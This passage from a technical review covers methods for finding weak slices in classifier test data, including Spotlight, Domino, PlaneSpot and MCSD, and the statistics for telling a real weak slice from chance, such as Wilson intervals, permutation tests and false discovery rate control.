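The experiment supports the claim that image quality is linked to failures, but not the claim that learned features hide them. The team didn't cluster the classifier's own vectors on the same images, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing so would have found the same slices.

Sohoni and colleagues' argument implies that a classifier that does worse on blurred X-rays of sick patients than on sharp ones must separate the two at least partly in its latent space. But its feature vectors may not show why it does worse. For example, the vectors for a blurred image of fluid and a sharp image of very little fluid might both end up among those of healthy patients. Clustering the classifier's features would then put the two kinds of failure together, while the frequency curves could separate them.

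### Choosing and combining features

A sensible default is a broadly trained network whose training images resemble the test images. For ordinary photographs this could be CLIP; for X-rays, a network trained on scans and reports; and for satellite images, a self-supervised network trained on images from the same kind of sensor. The classifier's own late layer is the best first choice when the analyst suspects a spurious correlate or has no suitable outside network. Influence embeddings are worth the extra work when the training data are available and the aim is to identify which training examples caused the errors. Direct measurements of the image are a useful addition when the suspected cause is blur, noise or a particular machine.

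Before studying the clusters, one can test the choice of feature vectors by labelling 100 images by an attribute that might matter, such as whether a field is bare or green, and checking how often nearest neighbours in the latent space share it. If they share it no more often than random pairs do, clustering those vectors is unlikely to find a slice based on that attribute.

Each source misses different things, so there is a good case for using two. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) combines them to find spurious correlates. The method trains a second classifier with a strong penalty on large weights, which pushes it towards the simplest available rule, such as "sky means airplane". This exaggerates the difference between airplanes in the sky and airplanes on the ground. The method then clusters each class using the second classifier's outputs together with CLIP vectors, which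 help keep the images in a cluster visually similar. Its precision-at-10 was up to 35 points higher than that of earlier methods. Because the second classifier isn't the one under test, an analyst using this method should measure the original model's accuracy on every slice.

It is simpler to cluster the classifier's own features and an outside network's features separately, then compare the weak slices. A slice that appears only with the outside features may be a group that the classifier never learned to distinguish, as often happens with rare subclasses. One that appears only with the classifier's features may involve a cue that the outside network's features don't capture. If both produce much the same slice, it is less likely to be an artifact of one feature space.

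Two weak slices will share many mistakes because both are full of them, so the correctly classified images are a better test of whether the slices agree. In the earlier example of 200 images, the model classified 154 correctly, and 10 of these were in the weak slice. If a second set of features gave another weak slice with 10 correct images, the two slices would share fewer than one correct image on average by chance. Sharing seven would be strong evidence that both sets of features had picked out the same kind of image.

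## Should the clustering take the model's errors into account?

K-means doesn't use the classifier's errors, so it can split a group of images that the model gets wrong for the same reason. Suppose a class has 200 images, and the model gets all 40 foggy ones wrong and everything else right. If k-means splits the class by background colour, each cluster might hold 100 images, 20 of them foggy. Both clusters would then have 80% accuracy, the same as the whole class, so comparing their scores wouldn't reveal the problem with fog.

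Error-aware clustering uses the model's predictions, confidence or losses as well as the feature vectors. It usually finds more planted weaknesses than plain clustering does, but the accuracy of the slices it returns is harder to interpret.

The simplest way to account for the model's errors is to append each image's loss to its feature vector and then cluster as usual. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often fails, probably because the other features outweigh the loss. If a vector has 512 features with a variance of 1 each, the squared distance between two random images averages 1,024, and a loss with the same variance adds only 2.

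### Spotlight

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, don't divide up the latent space at all. They search it for one region where the model does badly. Each image gets a weight that depends on its distance from a movable centre μ:

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

Here xᵢ is the image's feature vector and τ controls the width of the region. The weight is 1 at the centre, 0.75 halfway to the edge and 0 from a distance of 1/√τ outwards. If ℓᵢ is the model's loss on image i, Spotlight chooses μ and τ to make the weighted average loss as large as possible:

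maximise Σᵢ kᵢℓᵢ / Σᵢ kᵢ, subject to Σᵢ kᵢ ≥ S

For a classifier, the loss is typically −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.05 when p is 95% and 2.3 when p is 10%. Without the minimum size S, the region would shrink onto the image with the highest loss. Spotlight starts with a region covering the whole dataset and gradually allows smaller ones. To find a second region, it multiplies each loss by 1 − kᵢ/max(k), which reduces the losses at the centre of the first region to zero, and searches again.

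The team compared the spotlights with clusters from ordinary Gaussian mixtures, using enough clusters that a typical one was about as large as a spotlight. On three of four datasets, the first spotlight had a higher average loss than any cluster. On the fourth, a set of Amazon reviews, two clusters had a higher loss but contained fewer reviews. Spotlight was bound to have an advantage, since it maximises the loss and the mixture doesn't. Still, the result confirms that plain clustering tends to spread a high-loss region over several clusters.

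For a model that guesses gender from photographs of faces, one region that Spotlight found contained mostly side views, another young children, and another black faces in poor light. The team also ran the clustering step from Sohoni and colleagues' method, which ignores errors. Its three worst clusters each mixed camera angles, lighting problems and hidden faces. On the Amazon reviews, the first region Spotlight found contained reviews in Spanish, which a model trained on English consistently labelled negative. Sorting by loss would have missed these, because the individual reviews with the highest losses were almost all reviews with wrong labels. But one of the clusters made without using errors also contained many Spanish reviews, and on chest X-rays the team wasn't convinced that Spotlight worked better than looking through the worst mistakes. The researchers themselves judged by eye what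 the images had in common.

The user has to choose S, which sets the size of the region. The team tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data and settled on 2% for images, because smaller regions showed no common theme and larger ones were too broad.

### Domino's mixture model

Domino keeps the idea of dividing the whole dataset into clusters, but makes each cluster account for the model's predictions as well as the feature vectors. It fits a Gaussian mixture with two extra terms, choosing the parameters that maximise this log-likelihood:

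L = Σᵢ ln Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

P(j) is slice j's share of the images, and P(zᵢ | j) is the slice's density at the feature vector zᵢ, as in an ordinary mixture. P(yᵢ | j) is the share of the slice with the same true label as image i, and P(ŷᵢ | j) is the share with the same predicted label.

Within a single true class, P(yᵢ | j) is always 1, so only the predictions make this model differ from an ordinary mixture model. The exponent γ (gamma) sets how much weight the predictions get, and at γ = 0 they have no effect.

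Suppose two cropland slices are equally large, and the classifier labels 90% of slice A and 10% of slice B "Grassland". If an image is labelled "Grassland", that prediction multiplies the odds that it belongs to A rather than B by 9^γ. If both slices have a standard deviation of 1 on every feature, the image joins B only if its squared distance to B's centre is at least 4.4γ smaller than its squared distance to A's. Domino usually compresses long vectors to 128 features. If the two centres differ by half a standard deviation on each of these, the squared distance from a typical image in B's part of the space is 32 smaller to B's centre than to A's. With γ = 1 the threshold is 4.4, so such an image joins B because of its feature vector. With γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the threshold is 44, so the image usually joins A because of the prediction. They advise lowering γ when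 the slices look incoherent and raising it when the model does well on them.

When the team started the mixture model from k-means clusters, the final slices contained both correct predictions and mistakes, so they instead start each slice almost entirely within one cell of the confusion matrix. They fit 25 slices and return those where the predicted labels differ most from the true ones.

On the previous section's benchmark of 1,235 settings, Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. That figure reflects its features as well as its clustering, so the team also tested every method with the same image-text features. On rare and mislabelled slices in photographs, Domino's mixture then had a precision-at-10 of 0.639, about twice that of the next best method, by Sohoni and colleagues. Their method clusters each class without using the model's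 errors, so this is good evidence that using them helps.

On correlated slices, however, the mixture did worse than a very simple baseline that ignores the feature vectors and makes each cell of the confusion matrix a slice. A model that relies on a correlate makes its mistakes mostly where the correlate is misleading, so listing the mistakes is enough to find the pattern. In the chest drain example, by the radiologist's count, out of every 100 patients with a collapsed lung, the model missed about 0.8 of the 80 with drains and 3 of the 20 without, so nearly four fifths of the missed patients had no drain.

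But the cell of missed patients contains only 3 of the 20 patients without drains, and the model is wrong on all of them by definition. You therefore can't calculate the 15% error rate for patients without drains from that cell alone. Precision-at-10 doesn't penalise this limitation.

### PlaneSpot and SpotCheck

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, deal with the drowning problem by using fewer features. Their method, PlaneSpot, takes the images of one class and compresses the classifier's own late-layer vectors to two numbers, using a technique that tries to keep similar images together. It rescales these to run from 0 to 1 and adds the classifier's confidence in the true class, multiplied by a weight w:

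rᵢ = (sᵢ₁, sᵢ₂, w·hᵢ)

PlaneSpot then clusters these three-number vectors with a Gaussian mixture, using BIC to choose the number of clusters. It ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors, so a tiny cluster of mistakes doesn't automatically come first.

The same team built SpotCheck, a test in which the researchers know every weakness the model has. A program draws simple images of squares, rectangles, circles and text that vary in size, colour and texture, and a network is trained to detect whether a square is present. To plant a weakness, the team gives wrong training labels to images with one combination of features, such as orange striped squares with text on a speckled background, but keeps the test labels correct. The team confirmed that the networks classified almost none of the images with a planted weakness correctly, compared with about 99% of the other images.

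SpotCheck also sets a stricter standard than precision-at-10. A discovered slice belongs to a planted slice if at least 80% of the discovered slice's images come from the planted one. A method finds a planted slice only if the discovered slices that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its images. The discovery rate is the share of planted slices that a method finds. The false discovery rate is the share of discovered slices that belong to no planted slice, excluding models for which the method found nothing.

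Plumb and colleagues ran four methods on 100 synthetic datasets, each with one to three planted weaknesses. One method, Barlow, divides the images with a decision tree. The researchers then planted weaknesses in models trained on two collections of real photographs, COCO and OpenImages. For these models, they used looser thresholds and couldn't measure false discoveries, because a model trained on real photographs may have weaknesses nobody planted.

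| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic | False discovery rate, synthetic | Discovery rate, COCO | Discovery rate, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% | 39% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% | 56% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% | 61% |

PlaneSpot comes first in every column, but its lead on OpenImages is within the margin of error. Every method did worse on COCO despite the looser thresholds, so the rates on synthetic data are weak evidence of how often a method would succeed on real images.

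The results also depend on the features. When the team replaced Domino's CLIP features with the classifier's own, Domino's discovery rate on the synthetic images rose from 64% to 80%, about the same as Spotlight's. Drawings of coloured shapes are probably a poor match for CLIP's training images.

As the number of planted weaknesses rose from one to three, every method found a smaller share of them, and the false discovery rate increased. The share found also fell on COCO. Most earlier tests used models with only one planted weakness, so their scores may overstate how well the methods work on real models with several.

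The main cause was that the methods often merged two planted weaknesses into one slice. For PlaneSpot, 57% of the images in the weaknesses it missed were in merged slices. The team looked at the two-dimensional maps for the ten datasets where this was worst. In eight of them, a person could easily see the weaknesses as separate groups, so the clustering had merged weaknesses that the features kept apart. Using the model's errors may add to the problem, because images from different weaknesses are alike in that the model has low confidence in the correct answer for them.

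Using the error information raised PlaneSpot's discovery rate. On 20 datasets set aside for tuning, the rate was 57% with w = 0, which leaves only the map. It rose to 95% with w = 0.025 and was 87% with w = 0.1. The features and the clustering algorithm were the same throughout. A related test on 50 datasets supports the idea that the confidence has too little influence when the vectors are long. PlaneSpot found 85% of the weaknesses with a two-dimensional map, 66% with eight dimensions and 53% with sixteen.

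The improvement from 57% to 95% is probably larger than it would be in practice. SpotCheck's networks fail on practically every planted image and almost nowhere else, so a mistake is strong evidence that an image belongs to a planted group. If a real model gets 70% of a weak group right and 90% of the rest, a mistake is much weaker evidence, and errors can't distinguish most of the weak group from the other images the model gets right.

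The settings also had large effects. Spotlight found 88% of the weaknesses on the tuning datasets with a minimum size of 1% or 2%, but only about 49% with 0.5% or 4%. The 1% and 2% settings were good at finding weaknesses of different sizes, so a single setting may not find every weakness in a model. Domino found 48% with γ = 5 and 72% with γ = 10. On a real model, an analyst doesn't know the weaknesses, so they can't tune the settings this way.

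### Optimising loss and coherence together

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, argue that a method should aim for coherence explicitly instead of hoping that clustering will produce it. Their method, MCSD, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. It first links each image to its ten nearest neighbours in the latent space, with qᵢⱼ = 1 if image j is one of image i's neighbours and 0 if not. The compactness of a slice S is

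MC(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ qᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs i, j in S

This is the average number of an image's ten nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. It can follow a long or curved group of images, because only the links between neighbours matter and not the distance from a centre. MCSD then gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and solves

maximise Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn

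The first sum rewards high loss and the second rewards compactness. The user chooses λ, which sets the balance between them, and α, the largest share of the n images that the slice may contain.

Suppose λ is 1 and a correctly classified image has a loss of 0.05. If eight of its neighbours are in the slice, and it is a neighbour of eight images in the slice, adding it raises the total by 16.05. Adding an isolated mistake with a loss of 2.3 raises the total by only 2.3. MCSD can therefore include correct predictions when they are surrounded by mistakes.

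The team tested it on 886 publicly available settings from the Domino benchmark. The table gives precision-at-10.

| Method | Correlated | Rare | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD leads in precision by about 9 to 11 points on all three kinds. Its slices also had the highest compactness, but MCSD maximises compactness, so the precision figures are better evidence. They aren't comparable with the scores for influence embeddings in the previous section, because Domino scored differently in the two studies.

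PlaneSpot, the best method on SpotCheck, is last here. One likely reason is that Yu and colleagues used CLIP features for the image experiments, while PlaneSpot normally uses the classifier's own. The benchmark also counts a slice as weak if its accuracy is only 10 points lower, so the classifier's confidence is a weaker clue than in SpotCheck. The methods rank differently on different benchmarks, so it makes sense for an analyst to try two of them.

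The team also applied MCSD to a model that recognises blond hair in photographs of celebrities. The model recognised 76.4% of blond people, but only 33.8% of those in MCSD's slice. A random sample of that slice showed only men. Domino's slice had nearly the same accuracy (34.6%), but men made up somewhat more than half of its sample. Since MCSD needs only a loss for each example, it also works for tasks other than classification. When it was applied to a model that detects pedestrians in driving scenes, a sample of MCSD's slice contained only images taken at night.

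### Mistakes picked out of a good group

A method that uses the model's errors may return the misclassified images in a group without the correctly classified ones. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly classifies 90% of images of "zebras with people". If a method returns only the other 10%, every image in the slice shows zebras with people and the model is wrong on all of them. Someone looking at the slice would naturally conclude that the model fails on zebras with people, when it usually recognises them.

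Domino's likelihood shows how this can happen. Take 100 such images that have practically the same feature vector, 90 of them classified correctly. If they form one slice, the prediction terms contribute an average of γ × (0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or −0.325γ, per image. If the mixture instead uses two slices at the same place, one for the correct predictions and one for the mistakes, the predictions fit perfectly and contribute zero. Splitting the slice's share between the two costs 0.325 per image. The net gain is

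0.325 × (γ − 1) per image

The split doesn't change the likelihood when γ = 1, and lowers it when γ is below 1. At γ = 10, Domino's usual setting, the split raises it by 2.9 per image, or about 293 for the whole group. Domino has only 25 slices to allocate, so it won't split every group this way.

The methods differ in how exposed they are to this problem. CB-SLICE is the most exposed because it clusters only misclassified images. Every slice therefore has an accuracy of zero, and CB-SLICE ranks slices by other criteria, including how consistently the model gives the same wrong label. PlaneSpot's confidence term can separate mistakes from correct predictions. Spotlight's weights depend only on the feature vector, so it can't drop a correct prediction that has the same vector as a mistake. It can still shift the region's centre towards places where mistakes happen to be common, and hundreds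 of dimensions give it many ways to do so. MCSD's compactness term pulls in neighbours whether or not the model got them right.

### What the accuracy of a slice means

K-means assigns an image to a cluster using only its feature vector, so it doesn't select images for being wrong. In the cropland study, the model got 10% of one cluster right. It should therefore also get about 10% right among new cropland images from the same source that fall nearest to the same centre, though random variation and the choice of the worst cluster can both distort this estimate.

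The estimate applies to a region of the latent space, which may not match any description in words. This matters most when the vectors come from the classifier's last layers. Those layers determine its predictions, so even k-means, which doesn't use the model's errors, may separate the zebras the classifier recognises from the ones it doesn't.

When a method uses the model's errors to form a slice, the slice's accuracy on those same images is low partly because the method selected for errors. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 images right and its 100 mistakes are scattered at random. There is no weak group to find, but a method that collects mistakes can still return a slice with 0% accuracy. Ten k-means clusters of 100 images each, which ignore the errors, would mostly have accuracies close to 90%.

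The slice's accuracy also depends on the method's settings. Yu and colleagues varied the size of MCSD's slice on the blond celebrities. The model's accuracy was 19.2% when the slice held 1% of the class, 33.8% at 5%, 48.9% at 10% and 67.7% at 30%. Each figure is the accuracy on the worst region of that size that the method could find, not the accuracy on blond men.

A partial remedy is to form the slice on one set of images and measure its accuracy on another. The rule that assigns the second set of images to the slice must not use the model's predictions on them, or it can pick out the mistakes again. MCSD's evaluation trains a small classifier to recognise the slice from feature vectors alone, then applies it to the test images. The difference this makes is clearest with λ = 0, when MCSD takes the images with the highest losses. At a slice size of 5%, these should all be mistakes, since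 the model gets nearly a quarter of the class wrong, but the corresponding slice of the test images had an accuracy of 27.8%.

Even an unbiased error rate for a region isn't the error rate for "zebras with people". To get that, someone has to name the attribute and measure the model on every image that has it, including the ones the method left out. Liu and colleagues use the discovered slice only to suggest an attribute. By their definition, the attribute is a systematic failure if, within the same class, the error rate is much higher on images with it than on images without it.

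Plumb and colleagues also collected new images. An earlier study had found that an ImageNet model recognised tench, a freshwater fish, partly by the hands of the people holding them, which suggested that it would do badly on tench that nobody was holding. On a two-dimensional map of the class, the model seemed to have trouble with underwater photographs instead. The team used Google Images to find 40 new pictures each of tench in people's hands, in nets and underwater. The model recognised all 40 of the tench in hands, 39 of those in nets and 35 of those underwater, so the missing hands were evidently not the problem. A slice made up only of the model's mistakes would have suggested that it did much worse on underwater photographs than it did.

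## How can one tell a weak slice from chance?

A model's accuracy on a small slice is a poor estimate of its accuracy on similar images. If the model labels 1 of a slice's 10 images correctly, its accuracy on similar images could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%. If it labels 10 of 100 correctly, the range is 6% to 17%.

These ranges are 95% Wilson intervals. For an observed accuracy p on n images, the interval is

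(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small slices. For 1 correct out of 10 it gives −9% to 29%. For 10 out of 10 it gives a range of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

Small clusters are easy to overinterpret, even with intervals. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) clusters test tasks by which language models fail them. In one cluster of 11 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed about 70% of the time, with a reported interval of 40% to 91.5%. For a model that failed all 11, the interval is 74% to 100%. Saban writes that the two intervals don't overlap, but both include the range from 74% to 91.5%.

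### The worst of several slices

A Wilson interval is meant for a slice that the analyst chose before seeing its accuracy. In practice the analyst looks at all the slices and picks the worst, whose measured accuracy is likely to be low partly by chance.

Suppose a model gets 70% of a class's 300 images right, and someone splits them at random into ten slices of 30. The slices don't differ in any meaningful way. Each slice's accuracy has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/30), or 8.4 points, and the worst of the ten will score about 57% on average. The best will score about 82%. In more than half of such splits, at least one slice falls more than 10 points below the class and would count as weak. Cutting the same 300 images into more slices makes this worse:

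| Random slices | Images in each | Standard error | Expected accuracy of the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 3.7 points | 68% |
| 5 | 60 | 5.9 points | 63% |
| 10 | 30 | 8.4 points | 57% |
| 20 | 15 | 11.8 points | 47% |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in common measures of how unequally a model treats different groups. They simulated 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 groups. Every measure they tried, including the gap between the best and worst group, overstated the true differences, and more groups meant a larger error. For the variance between groups, the size of the error has a simple form:

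expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

One can therefore estimate the sampling variance of each slice's accuracy as p(1 − p)/n and subtract the average of these estimates from the observed variance across slices. In the example above, the average is about 0.007. If the ten slice accuracies had a variance of 0.010, about 0.003 would be left, which corresponds to a true standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points. This estimates how much the slices differ overall, but does not identify which of them are weak.

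Bootstrapping, which means resampling the data many times to see how much a result varies, isn't enough by itself because resampling adds its own noise. When all the simulated groups had the same true accuracy, the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance missed the true value in all 1,000 simulations. Intervals from a version that also subtracts the resampling noise contained it more than 99% of the time. On real census data, apparent differences in recall between racial groups and between age groups were statistically indistinguishable from zero after this correction.

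### Which choices bias the result

Picking the worst slice favors slices that scored badly by chance. So does trying several values of k, or several kinds of feature vector, and keeping whichever gives the largest gap. The rule that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used on X-rays, with k from 2 to 5, can involve comparing up to 20 pairs of clusters before one is chosen. Error-aware clustering favors chance results even more, since it uses the mistakes to group the images.

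A single k-means clustering with settings fixed in advance is much safer. It doesn't use the model's mistakes, so the accuracy of any particular slice is close to a fair estimate. A small bias can remain because k-means fits its boundaries to these particular images. The analyst can also choose k without looking at accuracy. For example, *CB-SLICE* uses the silhouette score to pick k between 2 and 20 for its k-means baseline.

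Ordinary significance tests are unreliable for comparing clusters on the features that formed them. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) explains why with data from a single bell-shaped cloud. The algorithm divides the points, and the test then finds a significant difference that the division created. Cutting such a cloud down the middle gives halves whose averages differ by 1.6 standard deviations. A significant difference in brightness between two cropland clusters is therefore no evidence of two kinds of cropland if brightness helped to form the clusters. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) derives a p-value that accounts for the clustering step. A test of accuracy doesn't need this correction if accuracy played no part in the clustering.

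### Measuring on images that didn't choose the slice

The most direct remedy for selection is to use separate images for finding the slice and for measuring it:

1. Divide the test images of the class at random into two halves, keeping images of the same patient or place together.
2. Use the first half to scale and compress the features, choose k, fit the clusters and pick the weak slice.
3. Freeze all of these choices.
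4. Assign each image in the second half to the nearest centre, without using the model's predictions.
5. Report the slice's accuracy and its interval from the second half only.

If the slices are random, the worst of ten may score 57% on the first half but will average 70% on the second.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) saw a drop of this kind when they audited a language model. They compared error rates on questions with and without various properties, such as being long. On the discovery set, questions with a high density of entity phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest. The difference was only 5 points on the held-out set, so selection can exaggerate a model's strengths as well as its weaknesses.

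*Fisher-Glass Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) adds a check before the final measurement. It learns a rule that gives each image a degree of membership in a slice, and tests on five validation folds whether the rule works on other images. It then fits a final rule on all the discovery data, freezes it, and evaluates it on data not used in any earlier step.

Splitting the test set in half makes the accuracy estimate for each slice less precise. Measuring an accuracy near 60% to within 10 points either way takes about 90 images from the slice, so the slice needs about 180 in total. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits with 75 or 80 examples in each half, where half the examples had a property that raised the error rate. Their procedure confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 or 37 points for the procedure to confirm it 80% of the time.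 Finding nothing in a small test set is therefore weak evidence that the model has no weak slices.

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) shows both sides of this trade-off, though it tests proposed model improvements rather than slices. On a small wine dataset, testing on reused data yielded three discoveries from five hypotheses, while testing on separate held-out data yielded none. On a larger artificial dataset, with about 720 held-out examples per hypothesis, the stricter procedure found all three real effects and no false ones.

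### Shuffling the mistakes

A permutation test uses all the images at once. It asks how large a gap would appear if the mistakes had nothing to do with the clusters. The analyst leaves every image in its cluster, shuffles the right and wrong marks among the images of the class, and records the accuracy of the worst slice. After many shuffles,

p = (1 + shuffles whose worst slice is at least as bad as the real one) / (1 + all shuffles)

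The earlier figure of one in seven for three mistakes among eight images comes from a test of this kind, small enough to work out by counting.

Suppose the worst of ten slices of the 300 images has 15 right out of 30, which is 20 points below the class's accuracy. Chance would produce a result at least that bad only 1.2% of the time in a slice chosen in advance, but about 12% of the time in the worst of ten. The probability drops below 5% only if the worst slice has 14 or fewer right. If the slices differ in size, it is better to compare their gaps in units of standard error, because otherwise the smallest slices will tend to rank worst by chance.

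After each shuffle, the analyst has to repeat every step that used the mistakes. An analyst who tried four values of k and kept the largest gap must try all four again and keep the largest. With error-aware clustering, the analyst must also refit the clusters each time. Even when the p-value is low, the slice's measured accuracy may be lower than its true accuracy, so measuring it on held-out images remains useful.

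FailureScope shows that a shuffle test can mislead when the clusters depend on the data being shuffled. Saban clustered 1,253 tasks largely by the pass and fail marks of 18 models, and the clusters had an average silhouette of 0.140. Saban then shuffled each model's marks across the tasks 1,000 times, keeping its overall pass rate, and recomputed the silhouette each time. The shuffled values averaged −0.085, and none came near 0.140.

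This result is less decisive than it looks, because the cluster labels came from the real marks and Saban kept them fixed to avoid rerunning the clustering 1,000 times. Labels fitted to one set of marks will fit shuffled marks badly. A fairer test would cluster each shuffled dataset afresh and measure how high a silhouette the algorithm could get from noise. The test also measures how well separated the clusters are, not gaps in accuracy. Keeping the clusters fixed is right for a slice found by k-means without using the mistakes, because k-means would have produced the same clusters however the marks were shuffled.

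### Testing many slices

Often one wants to list all the weak slices rather than judge only the worst, which means testing each slice. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95⁸). *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, a tool designed with this problem in mind. It searches slices defined by recorded attributes, such as "married" or "age 20 to 30", but its tests would also work for clusters.

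Slice Finder compares the average loss μ in a slice S with the average in the remaining data S′. It uses Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different sizes and variances:

t = (μ_S − μ_S′) / √(σ²_S/|S| + σ²_S′/|S′|)

A tiny difference can be significant if the groups are large enough, so the tool also requires a minimum effect size:

φ = √2 · (μ_S − μ_S′) / √(σ²_S + σ²_S′)

An effect size of 1 means the averages are about one standard deviation apart. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the slice with 15 right out of 30 has t = 2.3 and φ = 0.47. Its p-value is about 1.3%, which would pass a 5% test if this were the only slice.

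There are several ways to allow for the other slices. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with ten slices each p-value must be below 0.5%. This limits the chance of even one false alarm, but it misses many real weaknesses. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the average share of reported slices that are false alarms. It sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

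p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ q·r/L

and reports the first r slices, where q is the limit. Suppose ten slices have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.013, 0.04 and six above 0.1. With q at 5%, the first three thresholds are 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015, so the procedure reports three slices. Bonferroni reports one.

Both methods need the number of tests in advance. Slice Finder keeps generating new slices, so it uses alpha-investing. This method starts with a budget for false alarms, uses some of it on each test and adds to it after each discovery. Slice Finder tests simple, large slices first and uses the whole budget each time. This works well if the real weaknesses come early, but a test that yields no discovery can leave no budget for later ones.

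Slice Finder's protection against chance findings is also incomplete, because it uses the same data to discard slices with small effects before testing the rest. If an analyst looks at 1,000 slices and tests only the ten that look worst, correcting for ten tests isn't enough, because those ten were chosen from 1,000. Repantis and colleagues avoid this problem by including every eligible property in the correction. The entity-phrase pattern that faded on held-out questions had a p-value of 0.008 by itself, but 0.28 after they corrected for all 34 candidates.

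A search that covers thousands of slices can produce many false alarms. Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C. (2022), in *AutoSlicer*, tested each slice at a threshold of 1%. On one dataset, their exhaustive search examined 30,000 candidates and flagged 317, when about 300 would be expected by chance if no slice were truly weak. The comparison is rough because the system drops flagged slices that lie inside other flagged slices, but such a list still needs further checking.

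*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models report false patterns when searching other models' behaviour. Without statistical control, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. Using half of each search's budget to test the proposed patterns on new queries brought this rate close to the 10% target, but the searches also found 36% fewer true patterns. SpotCheck's makers could also count false discoveries, because they had planted the weaknesses themselves.

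The tests use e-values, scores that average at most 1 when there is no real pattern, so a high score is evidence of one. The limit on the false discovery rate holds even when the tests depend on one another, which would suit overlapping slices from several clusterings of the same images. But the method requires strong evidence. With one common conversion from p-values, E = 0.5/√p, and a 10% limit, reporting a single slice out of ten requires a p-value of at most 0.000025 in the basic version, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg would accept 0.01.

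### Do the same slices come back?

A slice can also be an accident of the clustering. To check, the analyst can rerun k-means from new random starts and on subsamples, as when choosing k, and see whether the weak slice reappears. For each run, the analyst can find the cluster that shares the most images with the original slice and compute their overlap, which is the number of images in both divided by the number in either. If the original has 30 images, its best match has 28 and they share 25, the overlap is 25/33, or 76%.

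A clustering can score well overall even if one of its slices is unstable. The Rand index is the share of image pairs for which two runs agree on whether the two images belong in the same cluster. In a class of 1,000 images, a slice of 30 could break up completely and affect only 6% of the pairs. FailureScope clustered resampled tasks and reports an average of 0.99 on an adjusted form of this index, where 1 means identical clusters. Yet a rerun of its main analysis gave 23 clusters instead of 25.

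Stability is weak evidence that the accuracy gap is real, though. Clustering again from new random starts uses the same images with the same mistakes, so a cluster that scored high or low by chance will have the same score each time it reappears.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue in *GH-ESD* that a high error rate in a group needn't mean a systematic failure. They test whether errors become more common as examples fit the group's description more closely. For a k-means slice, one could check whether errors become more common towards the centre. Their main version uses the steepest trend among many small windows of examples, which brings back the problem that the largest of many results may be large by chance. Shuffling which examples are marked as errors and repeating the search would show how steep a trend chance can produce.

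### When images are related

All these calculations treat the images as independent. Neighbouring satellite patches often show the same crops, soil and weather, and two scans of one patient show the same body. If the model gets one image in such a pair wrong, it will probably get the other wrong too, so the second image adds little information.

Suppose the 100 images at the start of this discussion came in ten blocks of ten neighbouring patches, and the model always got a whole block right or a whole block wrong. Then 10 right out of 100 is really one block out of ten, and the interval is 2% to 40% instead of 6% to 17%. For less extreme cases, a standard approximation for the effective number of images is

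n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of images per patient or place, and ρ is the correlation between the marks of two images from the same one. Thirty scans from ten patients, with ρ = 0.8, carry about as much information as 11 or 12 independent scans.

The remedy is to treat the patient or place as the unit. Olesen and colleagues did this in their chest X-ray study by keeping one image per patient. One can also keep all the images and resample whole patients when calculating an interval. A permutation test must move a patient's marks together, because shuffling them image by image would break up related mistakes and make the observed gaps look more surprising than they are. Repantis and colleagues warn that their tests don't establish error control for data grouped in this way.

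No test can be very convincing when the data come from only a few places. DFC2020, the source of the cropland slices, has seven scenes. If a weak slice consisted of exactly one scene, that scene would be the worst of the seven one time in seven by chance, so the p-value couldn't be below 14%, however many patches the scene contained. *Better, Not Just More* also cites a contrary view, that proper random sampling is enough without special treatment of location. This is reasonable for estimating accuracy over the area the sample came from, but seven scenes are a poor sample of the world's farmland.

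### What the test set leaves out

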